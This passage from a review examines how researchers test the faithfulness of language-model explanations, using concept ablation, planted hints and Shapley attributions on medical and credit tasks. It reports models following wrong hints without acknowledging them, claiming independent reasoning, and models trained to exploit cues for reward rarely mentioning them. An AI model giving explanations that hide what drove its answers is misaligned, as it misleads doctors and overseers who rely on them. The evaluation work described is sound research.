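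The obvious remedy is to remove concepts in combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A record with nine concepts has 36 pairs and 511 possible combinations, so running each combination 50 times would require 25,550 responses for one patient. Shapley values average a concept's effect over such combinations, usually by sampling some of them.

### From words to concepts

Matton and colleagues, whose nursing example showed explanations that never mentioned gender, built the most complete version of this test for free-text explanations. They edit whole concepts instead of single words, because an explanation usually refers to a concept such as "the patient's vital signs", which the input may describe over several sentences.

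First, a second language model (GPT-4o in the experiments) reads a question and lists the concepts in it. It also records each concept's current value, suggests alternative values, and sorts the concepts into categories such as demographics or clinical tests.

GPT-4o then writes counterfactual inputs by rewriting the question for each concept so that the concept's value is either different or impossible to determine. Each rewrite is meant to leave everything else unchanged. For medical questions, the researchers only removed values, because it is hard to know what effect a small change in a clinical value should have, and they lacked the domain knowledge to check whether the suggested alternatives were plausible.

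Next, the model under test answers the original question and every edited version 50 times each, writing its reasoning before its answer. For the 30 medical questions, this came to 17,200 responses per model. GPT-4o then judges which concepts each explanation implies influenced the answer. Mentioning a concept isn't enough to count, because the model might describe the candidates' genders as irrelevant.

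These steps produce two numbers for each concept. The causal concept effect is the average change in the model's answers when the concept changes:

CE(*x*, *c*) = average over edited versions *x′* of D( P(*Y* | *x′*) ‖ P(*Y* | *x*) ).

Here *Y* is the model's answer and D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ over answers *y* of *p*(*y*) × ln( *p*(*y*) / *q*(*y*) ).

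The measured effect on the model's answers is 0 when the edit leaves their distribution unchanged, and grows as the distributions before and after the edit become more different. The explanation-implied effect, EE(*x*, *c*), is the share of explanations that imply that *c* influenced the answer, averaged over the original question and its edited versions.

Faithfulness on a question is the Pearson correlation between the two numbers across its concepts:

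F(*x*) = Σ (CE − mean CE)(EE − mean EE) / √[ Σ (CE − mean CE)² × Σ (EE − mean EE)² ].

The score is 1 if the citation rates rise in exact proportion to the effects, around 0 if the two are unrelated, and negative if the explanations tend to cite the concepts that matter least.

Matton and colleagues measure effects within one question because an explanation concerns one case. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for concept-based explanations, likewise compares an explanation of a single prediction with the effect in that case, but it also compares general explanations with average effects. Matton and colleagues hold the other concepts fixed when they change one, whereas *LIBERTy* passes each change through a causal model, so changing one concept can also change others that depend on it. If age affects a patient's medical history, the two methods can give different effects for age.

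### Pooling the results

Fifty runs give only a rough estimate. If a model's true HIGH rate is 80%, the standard error is nearly 6 percentage points, so random sampling alone can look like a small effect. Using raw counts can also make the KL divergence infinite, which happens if an answer that never appears in the original runs appears once after an edit.

Matton and colleagues therefore fit a Bayesian hierarchical model, which estimates all the effects together and lets related ones inform each other. For each edit, it sets

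ln[ P(*y*) / P(*y₀*) ] = *α* + *β* × *I*,

where *y₀* is one answer chosen as a reference, *I* is 0 for the original question and 1 for the edited one, and *β* is the effect of the edit. Each *β* comes from a normal distribution centred on zero, and all concepts in a category share the same spread. If clinical tests often change the answers, the spread for that category is wide and the model accepts large estimates. If demographic details rarely matter, it pulls their estimates towards zero. Concepts share information about the size of their effects but not the direction, since the same kind of detail can favour different answers in different questions.

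This makes better use of a small sample, but the assumption behind it could be a problem in a safety test. If one concept has an unusually large effect and nothing else in its category matters, the estimate of that effect will be somewhat too low.

The researchers use a second hierarchical model to estimate the correlations, because these are unstable when a question has fewer than ten concepts. They rescale CE and EE so that each question's correlation equals the slope of a line fitted through its points. They assume that the slopes for different questions vary around a common average, and report that average as the dataset's score.

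### What the medical questions showed

The 30 questions came from MedQA, a set of American medical licensing questions. Each described a patient and asked about a diagnosis or treatment.

| Model | Faithfulness | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.05 to 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.01 to 0.59 |

All three are old models. The oldest and weakest has the highest score, but the intervals overlap so much that the order could easily be wrong. The results suggest that the explanations were related to the causes of the answers but were not a reliable guide to them.

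Individual questions are more informative. In one, the model has to choose a long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman with anorexia who collapsed at cheerleading practice and is refusing fluids and meals in hospital. Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually chose cognitive-behavioural therapy. When GPT-4o edited the question to remove the statement that the patient was alert and oriented, Claude's most common answer became in-patient psychiatric care. Her mental status had the largest effect of the nine concepts (0.32), but none of Claude's explanations cited it. All of them cited her vital signs (0.07), and 96% cited her refusal of treatment (0.10). The score for this question was −0.27, with an interval from −0.75 to 0.22.

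Matton and colleagues point out that relying on the patient's mental status may be medically sound, since an alert patient may have less need of a hospital bed. But the explanations would mislead a doctor. A doctor who suspected an error in the vital signs would worry about the recommendation, while one who learned that the patient had become confused would have no reason to think it might change.

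Another question described a confused man whose flat was cold because the windows had been open all night, and asked which drug was responsible. The cold flat had an effect of 1.32 on Claude's answers, over three times that of any other concept, but Claude cited it as a reason in only 16% of its explanations. By contrast, GPT-3.5 scored 0.95 on a question about a blocked coronary artery. It cited the imaging result, which had an effect of 1.03, in all its explanations, and no other concept had an effect above 0.02.

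The method itself may cause some low scores. All of Claude's explanations cited the young woman's eating disorder, but removing the word "anorexic" had an effect of only 0.04. The edited question still said that she called herself fat and refused food, so Claude could have inferred the diagnosis. This is another case of overdetermination, which makes an accurate citation look false. Matton and colleagues suggest removing related concepts together but did not test this.

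GPT-4o also made errors in 10% of the 50 edited medical questions that the researchers checked, such as changing a concept in one place but not in another. The researchers checked the edits behind each individual case they reported, so these errors mainly affect the scores for whole datasets.

A correlation also ignores the overall size of the effects. For the young woman with anorexia, none of the nine concepts affected GPT-4o's answers by more than 0.04, so its explanations' score of 0.13 mostly reflects differences too small to matter. On a question from another dataset, about which of two office workers was productive, its explanations scored 0.80 even though the three concepts had effects of only 0.03, 0.02 and 0.03 on its answers. Anyone using this measure should look at the size of the effects as well as the score.

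### The chest-pain case as a correlation

The invented chest-pain case can go through the same formulas. There are only two answers, HIGH and LOW, and one edited version per concept. After the tester alters the ambulance arrival, the HIGH rate falls from 0.8 to 0.3, so

CE = 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2) ≈ −0.294 + 0.877 = 0.583.

The other effects follow in the same way.

| Concept | HIGH rate after altering it | CE | EE |
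|---|---|---|---|
| ECG finding | 70% | 0.028 | 0.95 |
| Age | 75% | 0.007 | 0.80 |
| Cholesterol | 80% | 0 | 0.40 |
| Arrival by ambulance | 30% | 0.583 | 0 |

EE is defined as an average of the citation rates over the original and edited records, but for simplicity the table uses only the original record's rates and assumes that the edits don't change them. Matton and colleagues also used only the explanations of the original questions. We wouldn't expect an explanation to cite a concept that has been removed, and in a spot check on the dataset where they replaced values instead, the citations stayed much the same.

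The correlation between the last two columns is about −0.82, mainly because of the uncited ambulance arrival.

Leaving out that one concept would reverse the result and hide a dangerous failure. If the second model had overlooked it when listing the concepts, the correlation for the other three would have been an excellent +0.87, because the explanations cite the ECG, age and cholesterol in the right order. The second model is most likely to miss concepts that nobody thinks of as medical evidence, so a tester should add administrative details such as arrival, ward and time of day by hand.

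KL divergence also exaggerates large changes. The ambulance changes the HIGH rate five times as much as the ECG does, but its CE is about 21 times as large. Measuring effects in percentage points would give a correlation of −0.73. The conclusion is the same, but scores from studies that measure effects differently may not be comparable.

Neither version records whether a cited factor raised or lowered the risk. If the model wrote that the patient's age lowered the risk when age had raised it, the explanation would get the same credit for citing age. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues checked whether the risk moved the right way, and a tester could catch this error by comparing the risk's movement with the direction stated in the explanation.

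### Prompts, examples and further training

*Towards Transparent Reasoning* (McMillan, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) used the same measure to test whether developers can make explanations more faithful. The researchers ran GPT-4.1-mini and two Llama 3 models on 20 MedQA questions, with 25 responses to each version of a question.

Adding worked examples to the prompt had no consistent effect. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.169 with no examples, 0.205 with three and 0.206 with ten. The smaller Llama model scored 0.286, 0.143 and 0.282 in the same three conditions. When the prompt asked for the explanation after the answer, GPT-4.1-mini had its lowest score on these questions (0.063) and the smaller Llama had its highest (0.418).

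Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, looked more promising. The larger Llama scored 0.084 without it and 0.217 with it, and the smaller one scored 0.019 without it and 0.286 with it. McMillan and colleagues caution that the tuned models may have scored higher only because they follow the prompt better. The untuned models wrote long, confusing explanations that were harder for the second model to judge, and their answers often changed sharply after any edit.

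Their data don't really support their conclusion that prompts and examples strongly influence faithfulness. The intervals are about 0.6 wide, so the tuned and untuned scores overlap heavily, as do the scores for different numbers of examples. The tuning result is in the same direction for both models and deserves a larger test.

One of the prompts hid the concepts behind placeholders, had the model select which ones it needed, and then had it answer with only those revealed. Hidden values could not affect the answer, so the model had to identify in advance everything it might use. This should have improved the scores almost by design, but they were only 0.120 to 0.253. The models may have selected concepts that they then cited but didn't need, or the measure may be too noisy at this sample size to show an improvement.

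### Asking the model what would change its answer

*Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) had models choose the edits themselves, much as Madsen and colleagues did with reversing edits. It gave six models 150 MedQA questions and asked each model to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make a specified different answer correct, then answer the edited question. For example, when MedGemma 27B changed a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, its heparin dose correctly rose from 1,500 to 3,000 units.

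Only 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%) succeeded. In 57.3% of the failures, the model's answer stayed the same. In one such case, GPT-4o mini changed the sex of a patient with bowel disease from male to female and then gave the same answer. A model's accuracy on the original questions predicted its success poorly. MedGemma answered 87.1% of those questions correctly and succeeded in 63.3% of its edits, while a DeepSeek model with 81.6% accuracy succeeded in 10.0%.

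Deb Purkayastha and colleagues say they are not measuring causal faithfulness, and an edit that fails to change the answer is hard to interpret. The target was the first answer option that differed from the model's own, so in some cases no small edit could have made that option correct. Language models also judged whether the edits were plausible, and no clinician checked them. Still, the answer didn't change in 385 attempts, so a doctor who asks a model what would change its recommendation may be told a fact that makes no difference to it.

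The same audit added a sentence about race and sex to each question, and 20.3% of the answers changed, but this figure doesn't isolate the effect of race or sex. The added sentence often gave the patient's age as 45 whatever the case said, so one question began with a 45-year-old white man who "presents with a 25-year-old woman". Some answers may have changed because the case no longer made sense, and others because of random sampling.

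## Planting a cue and checking whether the explanation mentions it

Ablation shows which parts of a record mattered, but a tester has to measure every effect and can overlook the concept that matters most. It can be simpler to add information, such as a line saying that a colleague thinks the patient is low risk. If the model's answer then changes from HIGH to LOW, the tester knows one cause of the change and can check whether the explanation mentions the colleague. The added information is a cue, which many researchers call a hint.

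### How the test works

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a typical version on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and which write out long reasoning before they answer. The procedure for each of 498 multiple-choice questions was:

1. Ask the question without a cue and record the answer.
2. Add a cue that points to a randomly chosen wrong option, and ask again.
3. Keep the case only if the answer has changed to the cued option.
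4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the cue.

The acknowledgement rate is then

kept cases that acknowledge the cue / all kept cases.

Young used six cues. One was a claim that a Stanford professor favoured the wrong option, and another was a claim that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Three others presented it as the answer given in the question's metadata, an automatic grader's key or a stolen answer key. The sixth moved the wrong option to position A without adding any text.

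The share of answers that moved to the cued option, averaged over the cues, ranged from 20.2% for one model to 44.6% for another. This share matters as much as the acknowledgement rate, because a model that never mentions cues but follows only one in a thousand is probably safer than a model that mentions half of them and follows most. *MedOmni-45°* (2025), a medical benchmark, scores how often models follow cues separately from how often they acknowledge them.

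### One known cause

The cue gives the tester partial ground truth about what caused the answer. The two versions of the question differ only in the cue, so if the cue changes the answer, an explanation that cites only the ECG has left out a cause of that answer. The tester can establish this without an expert's opinion or access to the model's internals.

The ground truth is partial because the tester knows only one cause of the prediction, the planted cue. A model's explanations might mention every planted cue and still omit another cause, such as the patient's arrival by ambulance.

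Some answers also change by chance. Suppose a tester adds the colleague's remark to the chest-pain record, and the share of LOW answers rises from 20% to 60%. The model would presumably have answered LOW without the remark in a third of the runs with LOW answers (20 of every 60). The explanations in those runs don't need to mention the colleague, so even a perfectly faithful model might have an acknowledgement rate of only 67%.

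*CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, for which a model is unlikely to give the cued wrong answer by chance. It also keeps only questions that the model answered correctly without the cue. A classifier that can only answer HIGH or LOW may give the cued answer by chance, so its testers should run each case many times with and without the cue and estimate how many answers would have changed anyway.

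### From inserted words to suggested answers

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, inserted ordinary words instead of suggested answers. They trained a small language model to propose insertions that would change another model's prediction, and tried four candidates at each of four positions. If the prediction changed and the new explanation contained none of the inserted words, they counted the explanation as unfaithful.

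In one example, the model compared a sentence about a musician in a black suit with the sentence "A tall person in a suit." When the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit" in the second sentence, the prediction changed from neutral to contradiction. The model's new explanation was that a man is not a tall person, and it didn't mention the colour.

The researchers also tried inserting random adjectives and adverbs. With both kinds of insertion, they found an unfaithful explanation for 37%, 52% and 59% of test cases for the worst model on each of three datasets. These are not failure rates for ordinary inputs, because the researchers searched for words that would change the prediction. Atanasova and colleagues also acknowledge that an inserted word might shift the model's focus to another part of the text, which then determines the prediction. The test is also lenient, because an explanation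 passes if it repeats an inserted word such as "blue" in any context.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to chain-of-thought reasoning in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As Young recounts, their cues included an expert's suggested answer and a pattern in where the answers appeared in worked examples. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them.

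*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) introduced the six types of cue that Young adapted. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25% of the cases where it changed the model's answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Models that learned to exploit cues for reward during further training mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Chen and colleagues also found that unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer, but Young found no consistent relationship between length and faithfulness across his 12 models, which included DeepSeek-R1.

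### Commercial models on medical questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. The first three used the same 100 MedQA questions.

The first was an ablation. Each model answered in up to five reasoning steps and supported each step with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then redacted one quotation at a time and asked again. Only 10–12% of the redactions changed the answer.

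They also calculated a damage rate, the share of redactions that made a correct answer wrong, and a rescue rate, the share that made a wrong answer correct.

| Model | Questions wrong at first | Damage rate | Rescue rate | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 8 | 5% | 31% | 92% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 14 | 11% | 14% | 86% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 | 9% | 22% | 89% | 84% |

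Removing steps harmed answers more often than it improved them, so accuracy fell for all three models. Afolabi and colleagues concluded the opposite because the rescue rates were higher than the damage rates, and they inferred that the explanations were often unfaithful. But the damage rate applies to the many questions a model first got right, and the rescue rate to the few it got wrong. For ChatGPT, damage to 5% of 92 questions is a loss of about 4.6 correct answers, while rescuing 31% of 8 is a gain of about 2.5.

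The rescue rates are also imprecise because they are based on only 8, 14 and 11 questions. A model is probably less certain about the questions it gets wrong, so almost any disturbance might change those answers. The researchers didn't rerun the original questions to see how often the answers changed without any edits.

The low share of redactions that changed an answer is weak evidence too, because exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. In the paper's example, the researchers redacted "recurrent bacterial infections" from a question about a baby with a rare immune disorder, but left in his repeated hospital stays for bacterial infections, his silver hair and his abnormal blood cells. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on the steps' influence.

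The second experiment planted a positional cue of the kind Turpin and colleagues had used. The prompt gave three worked examples whose correct answer was always B, followed by a question with a different correct answer. The models chose B in only 1–2% of cases, and no explanation mentioned the pattern. The omission doesn't count against the explanations, because the cue hardly affected the models' answers.

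After examples that always had B as the answer, Gemini scored 80% when B was correct and 97% when B was wrong, a result that deserves more attention than it received. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and it is the opposite of what a bias toward B would produce. Gemini may have been avoiding B, in which case its explanations did leave something out, or the order of the options may have affected it in some other way.

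### Following a wrong hint

The third experiment is the strongest. The researchers added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to each question. With correct hints, the models scored 99–100%, and with wrong hints they scored far lower than with no hint.

| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Answers matching the wrong hint | Explanations acknowledging it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
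| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

The 51% for Claude covers all 100 runs with a wrong hint, including those in which it didn't choose the hinted answer. The rate is the same among the 80 runs in which it did choose that answer, where it acknowledged the hint in 41. Claude was also equally likely to give the hinted answer whether or not it acknowledged the hint (80% of runs in both cases).

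The zeros may slightly understate how often the explanations mentioned the hint. A program searched the explanations for phrases such as "based on the hint", so it would have missed a statement that the question gives B as the answer. Its rules for excluding explanations that rejected the hint would apparently also have discarded a sentence like "Although the findings fit A, the hint says B", which openly acknowledges the hint. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found no errors, so these gaps probably don't explain most of the result.

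The prompt also asked for only two to four sentences of reasoning, and a model might reasonably treat a line that calls an answer correct as part of its instructions. Neither point would help a patient who saw only the reply. On most questions, the hint led the models to give a wrong answer, which they then supported with medical reasons. Two of the models gave no sign of where the answer had come from.

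In the fourth experiment, the models answered 30 questions from a medical forum. Five physicians and ten lay people rated the answers from 1 to 5. The physicians preferred ChatGPT, giving it 4.03 for medical accuracy, compared with 3.65 for Claude and 3.49 for Gemini. They also rated its answers least likely to cause harm. The lay people trusted all three about equally, with scores from 3.83 to 3.98.

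Lay people also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate (a correlation of −0.37) or more complete (−0.38). They tended to trust Gemini's answers more when physicians rated them more accurate (0.47). Each of these correlations is based on 30 questions. The researchers calculated 45 correlations in total, and about two would look significant by chance. The raters also agreed only moderately with each other.

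The abstract describes the physicians' ratings as assessments of faithfulness, but the physicians scored qualities such as logic, accuracy and completeness, which readers can judge without knowing what caused the model's answer. The study's evidence of unfaithfulness therefore comes mainly from the wrong hints.

### Three ways to judge the same explanations

Afolabi and colleagues used one program to detect acknowledgements. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, examined how much this choice matters, using the 10,276 cases from *Lie to Me* in which a text cue had changed the answer. He judged every case in three ways:

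- A keyword search looked for phrases such as "the professor suggested" and found acknowledgements in 74.4% of cases.
- A combined method accepted everything the keyword search had found and passed the rest to three language models, which decided by majority vote. It gave 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the cue had served as a reason for the answer, and gave 69.7%.

The choice of method also changed the models' rankings. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 under the combined method (98.9%) and seventh under Claude (68.3%). OLMo-3.1-32B ranked ninth under the combined method (71.9%) and third under Claude (81.0%).

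Most of the disagreement came from two types of cue.

| Cue | Cases | Combined method | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Stolen answer key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Grader's key | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |

The keyword search's overall figure is less certain than the other two. Its rates for the five types of cue average about 82% when weighted by the number of cases, but its rates for the 12 models average about 74%, so one of these breakdowns must contain an error. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the combined method and Claude.

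### Mentioning a cue and admitting its influence

The gap is large for the professor's opinion because models often write that the professor suggested B, analyse the chemistry, and conclude that the answer is also B. The keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement, but Claude usually doesn't, because the explanation presents the chemistry as the reason. Among the cases about the professor, 883 passed the combined method but failed Claude's stricter standard, and only 2 did the reverse.

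Young considers both readings defensible, and he cannot say which method was more accurate without human judgements. But the stricter standard is closer to what faithfulness means. In all these cases, the model gave a different answer without the professor's opinion, so a claim to have reached B independently is probably false. An explanation that mentions the cue and then denies its influence could mislead a reader more than one that leaves it out.

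The same problem could easily arise in a hospital. A model might explain a low-risk prediction by writing, "The referring doctor considered the patient low risk, and the ECG independently supports this." This explanation mentions the cue, which is the doctor's opinion. But if the model answers HIGH whenever that opinion is missing, the word "independently" is untrue.

Some studies still count any mention of the cue. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) instructs its judge to accept any reference to a professor, an academic authority or Stanford. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) is stricter. Its cues described a user's outlook, such as liberal or conservative, and the reasoning had to state a decision to tailor the answer to that outlook.

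All 15 open-weight models tested mentioned the cue less often when it came from a software tool than when identical text appeared in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also mentioned it less often when they had to infer the outlook from raw material such as emails. Hospital software often retrieves notes from a patient's record and passes them to the model, so testers who put every cue in the user's message could overestimate how faithful the explanations will be.

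The result also depends on which text the tester reads. Young searched for keywords and found acknowledgements of the hints in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Afolabi and colleagues judged only the short explanations in the replies, so they would have missed any mention of the hints in hidden reasoning. A doctor who sees only the reply would miss it too.

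### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation that leaves out a cue may only be incomplete, and that the reasons it does give may still be real. They suggest that if a model omits the cue only for brevity, some of its other explanations for the same question should mention it.

They therefore sampled 128 responses per question from three small models and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* explanations would mention the cue. With a professor's opinion as the cue, this chance reached almost 90% for one model at *k* = 16, but stayed below 50% for the other two. It hardly rose for cues in the metadata or for black squares marking an option.

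The 90% is less impressive than it looks. If each explanation has a 13% chance of mentioning the cue, the chance that at least one of 16 does is

1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁶ ≈ 0.89.

A doctor normally reads one explanation, and in this example it would omit the cue 87% of the time.

If an explanation correctly lists the ECG as a factor but omits the colleague's opinion, what it includes may be true, but it is incomplete because the opinion changed the prediction. A doctor reading it also has no reason to check whether the colleague was right.

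### When models stop following cues

A cue test can judge explanations only when the cue changes answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that cues will change answers less often as models improve, which they call the vanishing signal problem. They propose measuring how well explanations help an observer predict a model's other answers, a measure that should remain informative.

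If a positional cue changes 2% of answers, 1,000 questions yield only 20 explanations to judge. If half of those explanations mentioned the cue, that rate would have a 95% margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way. The 20 questions would also be unusual, since the model was probably already unsure how to answer them.

But some cues still affect models' answers. The same three models that ignored the positional pattern followed explicit wrong hints in 74–85% of cases. Gema and colleagues also found that recent open-weight models gave many answers that matched the user's outlook, often without stating any decision to do so.

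If adding a colleague's mistaken opinion changes none of 1,000 answers, the true rate of change is probably below 0.3%, and a hospital can worry less about that influence. If a cue does change answers, and repeated runs rule out chance, even a few explanations that omit it show that the model's explanations do not always reveal such an influence.

A high acknowledgement rate is less conclusive, because developers could train a model to mention planted cues without making its explanations more faithful in other ways. Zaman and Srivastava warn about the incentive to do this. Models may also recognise an artificial cue as part of a test. Gema and colleagues found signs of this in up to 14.1% of one model's responses when the user's message stated the outlook directly, and excluded those responses from their main results.

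For a risk classifier, it is better to plant information that could really appear in a record, such as an earlier triage rating or a referring doctor's opinion. A model may be right to give such information some weight, so a changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake. But if an earlier rating changes the label from HIGH to LOW, the explanation should mention the rating, because the doctor reading it may know the rating is out of date.

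## Comparing stated reasons with computed feature attributions

A planted cue gives a tester one known cause of an answer, whereas feature attribution uses the model's behaviour to compute a number for how much each feature in the record contributed to the prediction. To test whether an explanation is faithful, the tester compares these numbers with the reasons it gives. However, the numbers depend on choices the tester makes, and several published studies compare them with something other than an explanation of the same prediction.

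### Shapley values in a credit decision

Most of these studies use Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a payoff among the players who produced it. Suppose a lender's model predicts an applicant's risk of default from two facts, a large debt and a missed payment.

| Facts the model sees | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
| Debt only | 30% |
| Missed payment only | 40% |
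| Both | 70% |

Removing the debt lowers the risk by 30 points, and removing the missed payment lowers it by 40. That makes 70 points, although the two facts together raised the risk by only 50. The Shapley method avoids this double counting by adding the facts one at a time in every possible order:

- If the debt comes first, it adds 10 points and the missed payment then adds 40.
- If the missed payment comes first, it adds 20 points and the debt then adds 30.

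On average, the debt contributes 20 points and the missed payment 30, which add up to 50. For *n* features, the value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ over *S* of [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ],

where *S* runs over every set of features that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when it sees only *S*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

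*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) lists three guarantees of Shapley values. The values add up to the total change in the output, features that contribute equally to every combination get equal values, and a feature that never changes the output gets zero.

Shapley values can also credit a concept when removing it alone doesn't change the prediction. For the elderly patient whose abnormal ECG and raised troponin were each enough for a high risk, the Shapley values are 30 points for each finding and 20 for age. But a doctor can't tell from the 30 points that correcting the ECG reading alone would leave the predicted risk unchanged.

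### Hiding features from a language model

With 21 features there are over two million combinations, so testers estimate Shapley values from a sample of them. They also have to decide how to represent a feature that is left out. SHAP, the most widely used method for estimating Shapley values, usually replaces the missing feature with values from other cases, called the background.

AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, did this for language models that read loan applications as lists of feature names and values. Their software starts from a background case and switches in the real applicant's values one at a time, in random order, running the model after each switch. The change at each switch is one estimate of that feature's contribution. The researchers averaged over four orders and five background cases, which by their formula takes

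4 × (21 + 1) × 5 = 440 model calls per applicant.

For 250 applicants, that is 110,000 calls for one model on one dataset. The researchers estimate about 1.32 million calls for the whole study, which covers four models and three datasets. The real number may be nearly twice that, because they also report that the software makes about 42 evaluations per order, not 22.

Random variation in the model's answers is another problem. The calculation uses the risk for "debt only" twice, once to calculate the debt's contribution and once as the starting point for the missed payment. If the model answers 30% the first time and 34% the second, the contributions no longer add up to the total. Naudot and colleagues prevent this by storing each answer and reusing it. The contributions then add up, but they can still be noisy because each stored answer is one random draw. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which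 computes attributions for risk assessments of financial text, measures this noise by comparing each feature's rank in one run with its rank in the averaged results.

### Agreement on three financial tasks

AlMarri and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The models predicted whether Polish companies would go bankrupt, whether borrowers would repay their loans, and whether the licences of financial employees in Hong Kong would lapse.

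In separate prompts, the researchers gave each model the name of a single feature and asked whether its impact would be positive, neutral or negative. They computed the direction by correlating the feature's values with its SHAP values across 250 cases. A correlation above 0.1 counted as positive, one below −0.1 as negative, and anything between as neutral.

| Model | Agreement, direction only | Agreement, direction with an explanation |
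|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |

Guessing at random among three answers would score 33%. The three datasets had only 47 numerical features in total, so luck could move a model's score by about 13 points either way, and only Gemma's score is clearly better than guessing. The 33% is also a rough benchmark, because a model that always answered "negative" would score much higher if most of the computed directions were negative. Asking for an explanation raised all four models' average agreement but lowered agreement in 4 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

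The bigger problem is that the prompts about features asked what a feature does in general, without showing the model a particular company or asking why it had judged that company to be at risk. A model might answer that debt usually raises the risk, and also explain correctly that one company's unusually small debt lowered its predicted risk. The study is therefore better evidence of the models' beliefs about features than of the faithfulness of their explanations.

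The question was also ambiguous. It asked what impact the feature would have "on the classification task", and a model could reasonably answer "positive" for any useful feature. For bankruptcy, "positive" might mean that the feature is good for the company or that it makes bankruptcy more likely. AlMarri and colleagues show two cases in which a model answered "positive" although the computed direction was strongly negative. They suggest that the models were reacting to words in the feature names, such as "profit", but the wording of the question could also have led to these answers.

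A single correlation can also hide how the model uses a feature. If a model predicted higher risk both for companies whose sales had collapsed and for those whose sales had tripled, the correlation could be near zero, and the study would classify sales growth as neutral.

### Loans and lessons

In a companion study, *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, the same group (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing real explanations. They asked three open models for a repayment probability and a brief explanation for each loan. They planned to compare these explanations with the loans' SHAP values, but they reported results only for general statements about two features.

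All three models gave the same answer about the debt-to-income ratio, that a high ratio makes repayment less likely. For Gemma, though, SHAP values showed high ratios raising the predicted chance of repayment. If the SHAP values are right, Gemma's answer fits standard finance but doesn't accurately describe how Gemma made its predictions. The models' answers about the other feature, the lender's credit sub-grade, matched their SHAP values.

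Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, compared stated reasons with computed attributions on transcripts of maths lessons, which models rated from 1 to 7 for the quality of the teacher's feedback. They used SHAP to identify the ten most influential sentences for small models trained on the task, while nine prompted language models listed ten sentences as the most influential. The lists shared only one or two sentences on average.

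This comparison provides little evidence about faithfulness, because SHAP was applied to different models from the ones that listed the sentences. The explanations could differ simply because the two groups of models rated the lessons differently. The trained models were also hardly more accurate than giving every lesson the same middling score, so there was little variation for SHAP to explain.

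Their deletion test is more relevant, because each model rated the transcript again without the sentences chosen to explain its own score. Across models, each deletion lowered the rating by an average of about 0.018 points for the trained models and 0.017 for the language models. This small difference hardly supports the researchers' conclusion that SHAP's choices were substantially more faithful. Increases and decreases also cancel out in this measure, so a correct list of five sentences that raised the rating and five that lowered it could score zero.

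Deleting the sentences the language models listed affected the trained models much less than deleting those identified by SHAP, but the language models' lists were not meant to explain the trained models.

### CC-SHAP

A measure called CC-SHAP at least compares an answer with the same model's explanation of that answer. Parcalabescu and Frank designed it to check whether the inputs that drive the answer also drive the explanation. It works as follows:

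1. Mask random parts of the input and estimate each input token's Shapley value for the answer.
2. Divide each value by the sum of their absolute sizes, so that only the relative contributions matter.
3. Do the same for every token of the explanation, and average the results.
4. Compare the two lists of contributions.

If *aⱼ* is the contribution of input *j* to the answer and *eⱼ* its contribution to the explanation, then

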